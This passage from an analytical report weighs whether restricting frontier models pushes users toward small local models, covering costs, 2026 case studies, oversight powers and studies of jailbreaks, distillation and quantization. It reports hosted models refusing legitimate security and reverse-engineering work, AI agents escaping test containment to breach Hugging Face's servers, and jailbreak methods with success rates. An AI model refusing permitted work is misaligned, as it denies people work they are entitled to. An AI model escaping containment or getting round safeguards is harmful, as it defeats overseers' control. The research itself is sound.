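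In each case the company that makes the operating system or browser chose to include the model, again for ordinary reasons. A built-in model can summarise a message without sending it to a server, and the company doesn't pay for the computing because the model runs on the user's processor and battery. Apple and Google also let other developers' apps use the built-in model without a charge per request, so an app developer who wants a cheap summary may never consider a hosted model.

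The number of devices that run small models is harder to establish than the number sold. Apple reported 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, but many of them could not run its model, which at first required an iPhone 15 Pro or later, or a Mac or iPad with a sufficiently recent chip. Chrome can run Gemini Nano only on devices with enough free storage and processing power. A device can also contain a model that its owner never uses. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about displacement, because the owners did not leave a frontier model to get these ones.

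### A million classifications a month

This example shows when cost alone would lead someone to choose a local model. Suppose a company wants to sort a million short messages a month into categories. Each request has 300 input tokens and 2 output tokens, or 300 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a month. The prices below are round figures for illustration, and readers can replace them with any provider's current rates.

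In this hypothetical comparison, the frontier model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the cheap hosted model costs $0.10 and $0.40. The local model runs on a computer that costs $2,000 and lasts three years, or about $56 a month. At the 0.093 seconds per answer that Cersosimo measured, a million tasks take about 26 hours. If the computer draws 300 watts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for those tasks adds $1.55. One hour of a technician's time each month adds $60.

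| Option | Fixed cost per month | Cost per million tasks | Total for one million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, hosted | $0 | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| Cheap model, hosted | $0 | $31 | $31 |
| Small local model, computer already owned | $60 | $1.55 | $62 |
| Small local model, new computer | $116 | $1.55 | $117 |

The cheap hosted model wins at this volume. Its cost rises with every task, however, while most of the local model's cost is fixed. The local model on a new computer becomes cheaper at

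$$\frac{\$116}{\$30.80 - \$1.55} \approx 4 \text{ million tasks a month}$$

and on a computer the company already owns, at about 2 million. One machine could handle up to 28 million at Cersosimo's speed, so there is plenty of room above the crossover, even if a cheaper computer turned out to be several times slower. Compared with the frontier model, a new computer pays for itself at only 75,000 tasks a month.

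Labour matters more than electricity in this calculation. For a hobbyist who already owns a computer and doesn't count the hours spent on it, the local model is cheapest at any volume. A company may need far more than an hour of labour a month, at least initially. Harman Kaur of the software company Tanium described to IT Brew the decisions involved in choosing, hosting and evaluating an open model, and developers in SlashData's survey named deployment, scaling and maintenance among their main difficulties. At ten hours of labour a month, the break-even point for a new computer rises to over 22 million tasks.

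Accuracy can matter more than any of these sums. Each extra percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more correct answers a month. If correcting a mistake costs one cent, the frontier model has to be about 15 points more accurate than the cheap hosted one to justify its price, but at ten cents a mistake, 1.5 points are enough. The frontier model's bill can rise sharply if it reasons before it answers, because operators charge for the reasoning as output. With 200 tokens of reasoning per message, the monthly bill would be $6,550.

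For this workload, a company can cut its costs by about 98% and still use a model whose operator could monitor its use. Cost favors a local model only at high volumes, or where someone already has the machine and the time to maintain it. A limit on frontier models would hardly change the decision, because the price gap is already so wide. It would matter more to customers who pay the frontier price because they need the extra ability, and for whom a small model is the poorest substitute.

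## Whether restrictions drive people to other models, and to which

Several events in 2026 give some evidence of people leaving a frontier model because of a restriction, which download counts and price comparisons can't show. In most of these events a hosted model refused security work, and in one a government order took two models off the market. The second premise is about moves to small models, so the size of the replacement model matters as much as the move itself.

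### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran the attacker's code on a company machine. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the attack. The models had escaped containment during a test.

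The investigators wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They tried hosted frontier models first. The work meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

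This is good evidence of displacement because Hugging Face preferred a hosted frontier model and switched only after that model refused. The company also mentions an ordinary reason to switch, that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems, but describes this as a second benefit of a move it had already made.

But Hugging Face is an unusual victim because its business depends on open-weight models. It had the hardware and skills to switch to one during the incident, and it has an interest in telling the story. Its co-founder Clement Delangue responded by calling for more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", according to a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The company was more restrained in its incident report. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own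 infrastructure, and added that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The replacement, GLM-5.2, was also large. It has 744 billion parameters, and TensorFeed recommends data-centre chips for running it at production speed. A commenter on Hugging Face's report asked what this meant for victims with less hardware, and whether Qwen3.6 27B, which counts as small, would be "enough" to analyse such an attack. Another replied that four of NVIDIA's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2. Neither reported a test, so it remains unclear whether a small model could have done the job.

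The displacement may not have lasted. On 21 July OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users fewer refusals. AsiaOne also quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who accepts that the safeguards create an opening for competitors but thinks American developers should control access more finely instead of removing the safeguards. If such programmes work, customers who are refused may turn to other models for only a few days.

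### Other security researchers

Others besides Hugging Face have met refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests. In July 2026 TechCrunch interviewed security researchers about the problem, and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports their views in French.

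Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and of limits that changed almost daily, even inside the relaxed-access programmes. He thinks this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM, which they can run locally without anyone's approval. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that refusals often affect legitimate work because defenders sometimes need to ask a model to exploit a bug to confirm that it is real and worth fixing, and attackers can make the same request. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said that outside Anthropic's programme the tools become almost useless once they detect security work.

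Paolo Stagno's team at Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed software flaws, also uses local models, but for secrecy. It uses frontier models for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. It prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, because a valuable flaw might otherwise leak to a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. Stagno finds the verified-access programmes infantilising, but his reason for keeping exploit work local would remain even if every restriction were lifted, so his team is not an example of displacement. A simple count of security researchers who use local models would still group him with the researchers Thompson describes.

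Giuseppe Cali, another of the researchers, uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but finds the flaws himself. People who work this way may have little reason to change models.

Security software vendors are also preparing for refusals. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that vendors are adding self-hosted open-weight models so that their products can pass a task on when one model declines it. Fifteen vendors founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in July to promote designs with interchangeable models. (A SOC, or security operations centre, monitors an organisation's systems for attacks.) Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, lists "smaller specialist models" among the alternatives, alongside frontier models and ordinary automation. Small models are therefore one design option, but there is no measurement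 showing that vendors have switched to them. Vendors have another reason to use several models. When Palo Alto Networks tested models on complex systems, none found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security group Talos, considers it unrealistic for most security teams to run frontier-class models themselves. A team without servers can use GLM-5.2 through a cloud service, try a small model on a workstation, or work without AI. A shift to small models is most plausible among these teams, but they are also the group with the fewest published cases.

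### Blocked reverse engineering in November 2026

Hobbyists are another group with little hardware. In the autumn of 2026, many of them used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two hosted coding agents, to take over devices they owned. They replaced the software on smart televisions, turned baby monitors into AI assistants and revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, for 404 Media, that by November some were running into safety checks, warnings or account restrictions. One user who had reverse engineered Samsung televisions with Codex reported being banned for "cyber abuse".

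Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that the company was fixing the problem. His explanation covers only OpenAI, and Claude users had reported refusals too. While it lasts, an accidental block can still drive someone to another model as effectively as a deliberate one. But the developer can fix it with little loss of safety, so it is weaker evidence about the downsides of a restriction that a government or company wants to keep.

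Koebler reports that people doing this work suggest they are moving to alternatives that won't disable their accounts, and expects the work to shift to open-weight, local and uncensored models. Hobbyists with one graphics card would probably have to use a small model. But Koebler also expects the change to make reverse engineering less accessible to most people. Some users would give up instead of switching, which would lower *d*, the share who move, in the inequality given earlier.

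### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events of June 2026 were closer to an experiment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, its more restricted counterpart. Begeek attributes the directive at least partly to a report that users could get around the models' protections. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and it returned to general use the next day, while Mythos 5 reopened only to vetted American organisations.

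Security specialists expected the order to do damage. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said it set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The order is a useful test of whether restrictions push people to other models, because customers lost access whether or not they wanted to leave. If restrictions have that effect, other models should have gained traffic.

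*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked 446 models on OpenRouter and concluded that GLM took much of the share Anthropic lost. The table gives the paper's weekly figures, with Anthropic's volume calculated from its share.

| Week in June 2026 | Event | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | None | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% |
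| 9–15 | Fable 5 released, then withdrawn | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22 | GLM-5.2 released | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | Fable 5 still unavailable | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but that peak came in the week Fable 5 launched. Compared with the first week, before the launch, its share fell by only 1.5 points and its volume rose by over a fifth. Customers who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still sold, and their traffic would still count as Anthropic's.

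The larger difficulty is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal. Anyone who tried it that week might have been looking for a substitute for Fable 5, or might have been curious about a new model that cost a tenth as much. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 was not yet out, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, from about 63 billion before the withdrawal. Two of those days were a weekend, when use normally drops, but Monday's traffic was also below the earlier average. GLM traffic jumped only on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 was announced. This pattern fits a response to the new release better than developers rushing to replace Fable 5, although GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to serve as a replacement.

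The zeros in the table are also misleading. In the daily figures, GLM-5.1 alone handled 63 billion tokens a day in early June, almost 2% of OpenRouter's traffic. The weekly shares appear to count only GLM-5.2, which makes the family's growth look more sudden than it was.

A popular release can produce a jump in market share without any restriction on frontier models. *Quantitative Analysis* repeats a RAND figure, reported by Reuters, that Chinese language models' global market share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek-R1's release, although no frontier model had been withdrawn from sale at the time.

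Data from a second service, which routes requests from business software to hosted models, show a similar pattern. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its four days on sale, so there was demand for it. But Anthropic still took 61% of customers' spending in June, down from 65% in May and about the same as in April. Open-weight models handled 29% of tokens, up from 11% in April, and most of that growth came from DeepSeek, whose rise had begun earlier. GLM-5.2's customer count grew much faster than its token volume, which suggests that many customers were trying it but had not yet moved much of their work to it.

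Neither source can show a move to small models. *Quantitative Analysis* groups traffic by developer, not by model size. Its possible substitutes include one small model, Sakana AI's Fugu, a 7-billion-parameter model that coordinates other models, but it does not consider Fugu comparable to Fable 5. Vercel calculates its open-weight share from four Chinese developers that serve their own models, which leaves out families with many small models, such as Gemma and Qwen. Both services record only hosted use. A customer who switched to GLM-5.2 through either service left Anthropic's oversight but still sent requests to an operator that could keep logs.

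Some displacement may also have come later. A business that learned in June that a government could remove its main model overnight has a reason to keep a second one ready, even after the first returns. The technology analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some of their work to GLM-5.2. Four weeks of traffic data would show little of such a gradual change.

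### Chip export controls and the size of Chinese models

Restrictions can affect developers as well as users. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives Chinese laboratories a reason to use less computing power. They could do this by training smaller models or by building large mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters.

The best-known Chinese open-weight models are large and sparse. Only about 5% of GLM-5.2's parameters and 3% of Kimi K2.6's are active at a time, which reduces the chip time needed for training and use. GLM-5.2 also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, according to AINews' *GLM-5.2*. An ordinary model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Sparse attention limits the full comparison to a selection of the earlier tokens.

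A lab that responds to scarce chips in this way produces an efficient model that is still much too large to run on a laptop. DeepSeek also published small models distilled from R1, but they supplemented the large model rather than replacing it.

It is harder to establish whether the controls caused any of this. Developers outside China, including Google with Gemma 4, also build mixture-of-experts models, and lower costs are reason enough to do so. American and French companies also publish small models, though they face no such controls. Some Chinese buyers obtained restricted chips through smuggling, which makes the comparison less clear. A fair test would compare how model sizes changed in China and elsewhere each time the controls tightened, using every release and not only the famous ones.

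### Replacement sizes and the missing data

| Case | Reason for the move | Replacement | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Refusals | GLM-5.2 on its own servers | 744 billion |
| Researchers whom Thompson describes | Refusals and changing limits | Local models such as GLM | 744 billion for GLM-5.2 |
| Stagno's team | Secrecy | Local models | Not specified |
| Hobbyists | Blocks and account restrictions | Open-weight or local models, in Koebler's forecast | Not specified |
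| OpenRouter customers in June | Withdrawal, new release or price | GLM-5.2, hosted | 744 billion |
| Chinese laboratories | Possibly chip controls | Sparse models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | 744 billion to 1 trillion |

The replacement models that are named are all far too large to count as small, partly because people who lose a frontier model look for the nearest equivalent. GLM-5.2 came third on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, behind only Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, according to a ranking that AINews cites.

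A move to large open-weight models could weaken the case for restrictions more than a move to small ones, though. Suppose, as an illustration, that a large open-weight model enables 80% as much harm as a frontier model, has no oversight, and attracts every misuser who loses access. By the earlier inequality, the restriction then increases total harm if the frontier model's safeguards had been preventing more than 20% of the harm. For a small model with a tenth of the frontier model's potential for harm, the threshold was 90%.

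The cases are also a skewed sample. Security researchers who are unhappy about switching models have good reason to speak to journalists. Those who never had to rephrase a request, met no refusal or got verified access have less to tell, and criminals rarely give interviews. The cases can therefore establish that displacement happens, but not how often. They involve defenders and hobbyists, whose moves do not by themselves add misuse. They also come almost entirely from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders make the same requests, and someone refused help with a dangerous pathogen may behave quite differently.

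OpenRouter and Vercel could produce a better estimate from records they already hold. They would follow individual customers through June 2026 and compare those who had used Fable 5 with those who had not:

$$D = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

*A* is the share of tokens that former Fable 5 users sent to small models, and *B* is the same share for everyone else. Subtracting the change in *B* from the change in *A* removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a price cut. If small models' share rose by 4 points among former Fable 5 users and by 3 points among the others, *D* would be 1 point. *D* measures displacement accurately only if both shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful here. People who adopted Fable 5 within four days were probably also quicker to try GLM-5.2 or any other new release,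 so *D* could overstate displacement.

Records from hosted services would still miss people who switch to models run on a laptop. To detect those switches, researchers could check whether downloads of small models in formats for home computers rise after a restriction, and ask the people who download them what they would have used otherwise. Security teams could record how often models refuse them, as Bianco recommends, and note which model they used next. Frontier developers could check whether customers use their services less after a refusal. These records would mostly cover legitimate users. For deliberate misusers, the best evidence would probably come from criminal investigations that recover the models a suspect used and the dates of any earlier refusals or bans.

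## What oversight is lost when a model runs outside its developer's service

The argument's third premise is that small models get less oversight than the frontier models they replace. Part of a hosted model's oversight comes from the service around it, which users lose when they switch to a local model. The rest comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the model's parameters. A small model could refuse as reliably as a large one even if nobody monitors it, so the premise needs separate evidence for each part.

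### What the operator of a hosted model can do

An operator processes every request on machines it controls, which gives it six powers. It can require accounts to connect requests to a person or a payment card. It can log requests and replies and search them for patterns over weeks or across accounts. It can screen inputs and outputs with a classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous material. It can ban users, and it can correct a fault for everyone at once by updating the model or its filters. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after its release.

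An espionage case from 2025 shows what a developer can do when its model fails to refuse harmful work. By Anthropic's own account, published that November, the company detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in mid-September. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The model complied with many of the group's requests because each task looked harmless on its own. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. This was too late for the organisations already breached, but if the group had run a model on its own server, no AI company would have had records to investigate.

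The concern extends beyond hacking. In September 2026, it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Investigators would normally need the computer or a witness to discover similar use of a downloaded model at home.

Refusals and monitoring combine in a simple way. If refusals prevent a share *r* of the potential harm, and monitoring prevents a share *k* of what is left, the total share prevented is

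$$m = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - k)$$

This is the *m* in the earlier inequality. Suppose refusals stop 80% of the harm and monitoring stops half of the rest, so 10% gets through. Without monitoring, that doubles to 20%. Without monitoring or refusals, all of the harm gets through.

### The same powers on phones, servers and home computers

The table lists who holds each power in four other settings. The phone column describes a model that the device's maker has built in, such as Apple's.

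| Power | Built into a phone | On a company's server | With a third-party host | On a hobbyist's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | The maker knows the device's account, but not who asked what | The company, through staff logins | The host, if it requires accounts | Nobody |
| Log requests | Nobody centrally | The company | The host | The owner |
| Screen inputs and outputs | The maker, with filters on the device | The company | The host | The owner |
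| Ban users | In practice, nobody | The company | The host | Nobody |
| Correct faults | The maker, through an update | The company | The host | The owner |
| Withdraw the model | The maker, through an update | The company | The host, from its own service | Nobody but the owner |

The developer of an open-weight model has none of the powers in the last three columns. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. Security researchers at SentinelLABS compare published parameters to software files, which people can copy, modify and build into products that the developer will never see.

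"Third-party host" covers two kinds of business. Some hosts run the model themselves and sell its replies. They can do nearly everything the original developer could, though a host that promises to keep no logs gives up much of that ability. Others only rent out a machine where the customer installs a model. They can shut the machine down after a complaint, but they usually don't read the requests. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, even this power is often missing for small rented servers and home networks.

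Copyright enforcement has the same problem. European law assumes that rightsholders can turn to a few large platforms, but Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) points out that people who run models locally share no data with an AI company. This leaves no central place to send complaints or look for patterns, whether someone has copied a cartoon character or committed fraud.

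A misuser escapes far more by leaving a well-guarded hosted model than by leaving one that was already easy to manipulate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four frontier models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Newer hosted models also differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

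### Do smaller models refuse less?

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of small models' refusals. It covered 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers put 70 harmful questions to each model, first directly and then through 11 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful. When asked directly, 22 of the 59 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions.

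Two larger models did much better. StableLM-2 with 12 billion parameters answered 18.6% of the direct questions, while two versions with 1.6 billion answered 61.4% and 75.7%. In the Qwen3 family the gap was narrower:

| Qwen3 model | Direct harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% |

Under jailbreaks, much of the larger models' advantage disappeared. Averaged over all the attacks, Qwen3 14B gave harmful answers 40.6% of the time and Qwen3 4B 40.5%. Among the 59 smaller models, size barely correlated with the attacks' average success rate (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some elaborate attacks worked better on larger models, probably because the smallest ones couldn't follow the instructions. A few of the smallest models were also good at refusing. Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 answered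 only 12.9% of the direct questions.

Developers' choices in training seem to matter more than size, at least below 5 billion parameters. But the two "large" models in this comparison also have fewer than 30 billion parameters and so count as small, and none of the models belongs to the newest generation. The study therefore provides little evidence about the gap between today's best small models and frontier models. It also counts a harmful reply as a success even if the reply would be of little use. Wang and colleagues found that the weaker models often just repeated generic phrases.

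### Distilled models

Distillation can weaken refusals if the teacher's examples contain few of them. DeepSeek trained its student models mostly on reasoning problems. When Wang and colleagues asked them harmful questions directly, the 7-billion-parameter student answered 51.4% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student answered 27.1%. Other developers trained 1.5-billion-parameter students on R1-style reasoning that included safety examples. Across all attacks, 6.7% of one such student's responses and 1.6% of another's were harmful, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

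Harmless data can have the same effect, which is more worrying for anyone who downloads a modified model. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They did this once in the usual chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and once in plain text. They tested the distilled models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

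| Student | Harmful requests answered before | After distillation in plain text | After distillation in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation itself may not be the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions in chat format raised Qwen's figure to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did. The results also vary with the test. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, all three students still answered fewer than 6% after distillation. A careful developer would repeat safety training at the end, but many people who adapt open models for a particular job have no reason to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

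Training a student model to copy a safer model's refusals does not necessarily make it safer either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt in which only 3.1% of jailbreaks worked on the teacher, yet the students became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses, though it may also have undone some of the students' earlier safety training.

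### Quantized models

People who run a model at home usually run a compressed copy, and the developer may have tested only the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to 7 billion parameters in many compressed formats. In seven of eleven copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved, so checking text quality alone would not have revealed the drop.

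Other studies differ on whether quantization makes models more or less safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 models, quantization made attacks slightly less successful. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found both effects among three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. On a separate stress test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. The third model didn't change significantly.

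Kaya then made random changes to the parameters, as large as the rounding errors, and found that their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and enlarging them made it stronger. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding in each copy, which nobody can predict from the number of bits, so each copy needs its own test.

Q4_K_M, the format that home users most often choose, has a better record. It changed the refusal rate by at most 2.73 points in Kadadekar's data and did not change it in either of the two models on which Kaya tested it. Differences between model families are also larger than most of these effects. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of requests that would breach medical ethics, a wider spread than compression produced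 in any of them.

### Tests from December 2026

The company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and described it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five sets of tests and concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight.

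The testers reach closed models through their developers' own services, but run open-weight models locally without any safety classifier. Both setups are realistic for someone trying to misuse the models. However, a gap between a closed model and an open one reflects the service's filters as well as the model's training, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Comparing open-weight models of different sizes within the index would be fairer, since they all run under the same conditions.

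Two days later Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the results. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each request five times per model in an environment without internet access. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, compared with 8.4% for the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%. "Small" and "Flash" are product names, not parameter counts. Arena tested no closed models, so the ranking cannot show whether hosted ones would do better.

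Repeating a request overcame some refusals. The average model complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests. If each attempt had independently had a 15% chance of success, the figure would have been about 56%, so a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, though this is far from certain. An operator can notice someone who keeps rewording a request for malware and close the account, but nobody can stop a person who runs the model locally from trying again.

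All these results describe models as downloaded, but anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals. Oversight therefore prevents almost none of the harm from determined misusers of local models, large or small, unless the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Refusals remain useful against careless or merely curious people, who probably far outnumber the determined ones.

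### Model servers left open to the internet

Some small models have less oversight than a hobbyist's, because strangers can use them without the owner's knowledge. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, scanned for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

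The headline number overstates how many servers were available at once. More than a third appeared in only one scan, while about 23,000 produced three quarters of all sightings. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a separate count of roughly 25,000 in April 2026, and describes a 22-fold increase from the 1,139 that Cisco's security researchers had identified in September 2025. Much of this increase probably reflects more thorough searching, since SentinelLABS was already seeing far more than 1,139 servers in 2025.

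Most of these servers appear to run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, followed closely by 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that had little effect on refusals in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, was on 48% of servers. SentinelLABS also found standard "uncensored" settings on at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, but its scan could detect only settings that servers exposed publicly.

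An attacker who finds an open server can use it to generate phishing messages or spam without having an account or paying, and the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the servers let the model use tools, for example to run code or call other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because an outsider could then act through someone else's machine. It is also difficult to find the person responsible, since the researchers could not classify the network of nearly a fifth of the servers.

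The scan recorded which models were available and how their owners had set them up, but not what anyone asked them. It is therefore good evidence that unsupervised capacity exists, but only weak evidence of misuse. It also misses every local model whose owner kept the default setting, which is presumably most of them.

### Privacy, company logs and built-in filters

The loss of central monitoring also protects privacy, which is one reason people choose local models. A thief could steal a hosted model's logs, or a court could demand them, and most people who want to avoid that are not hiding misuse. This benefit depends on competent set-up, as the open Ollama servers show. If a company connects a local model to its internal documents and leaves the server exposed, an outsider may be able to get the contents by prompting the model.

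Organisations can also replace much of the lost oversight themselves, as the hospitals that log their own models do. A company has one advantage over an AI developer because it knows its staff and what their jobs require. But it sees only its own users. Anthropic could connect attacks on about thirty organisations because they all passed through one service, whereas separate company logs would each have contained a fragment at most. A company also has less reason to look for harm to outsiders than for leaks of its own data.

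Models built into phones come with their makers' filters, but a phone has little spare memory and power to run them. Wang and colleagues tested a filter with only 1 billion parameters, about the size a phone could run. It roughly halved the success of most attacks, but reduced the success of one of the more sophisticated attacks by only 2%. Retraining the model itself worked better. On three of the weaker models, training against simulated attacks cut the average success rate from 58% to 10%, although it gave almost no protection against attacks spread over a long conversation.

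A phone maker can do this retraining and deliver the result in an update, so built-in models are easier to correct than ones people download themselves. But the maker's safeguards apply only to its own model, and the same phone can also run a downloaded one, such as PrismML's compressed 27-billion-parameter model.

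## Which abilities survive when a model is made smaller

Weak oversight of small models matters only if those models can do serious harm, as the fourth premise claims. Shrinking a model weakens some abilities more than others. A small model can store far fewer facts than a large one but can keep much of the reasoning skill, and it tends to be less reliable on long tasks. How far small models trail frontier models therefore depends on which ability researchers measure.

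### Facts per parameter

Nobody can work out the year a museum opened from general principles, so a model either has that fact in its parameters or must look it up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such facts fit. They trained language models from scratch on biographies of imaginary people, with birth dates, universities and most other details drawn at random. Random details have no pattern that a model could use to save space, so the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the capacities of a small model and a very large one are:

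$$8 \text{ billion} \times 2 = 16 \text{ billion bits} \qquad\qquad 1 \text{ trillion} \times 2 = 2 \text{ trillion bits}$$

The larger model can hold 125 times as much knowledge as the smaller one. But the smaller model's 16 billion bits still exceed the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate at fewer than 14 billion bits.

Real models probably store less than 2 bits per parameter. The experimental models reached that level only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and they stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell to a twentieth, although marking the useful text with a special label recovered most of the loss. Storing each parameter in 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but a common 4-bit method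 cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 5.6 billion bits. Compression may remove less from a model that isn't already storing as many facts as it can.

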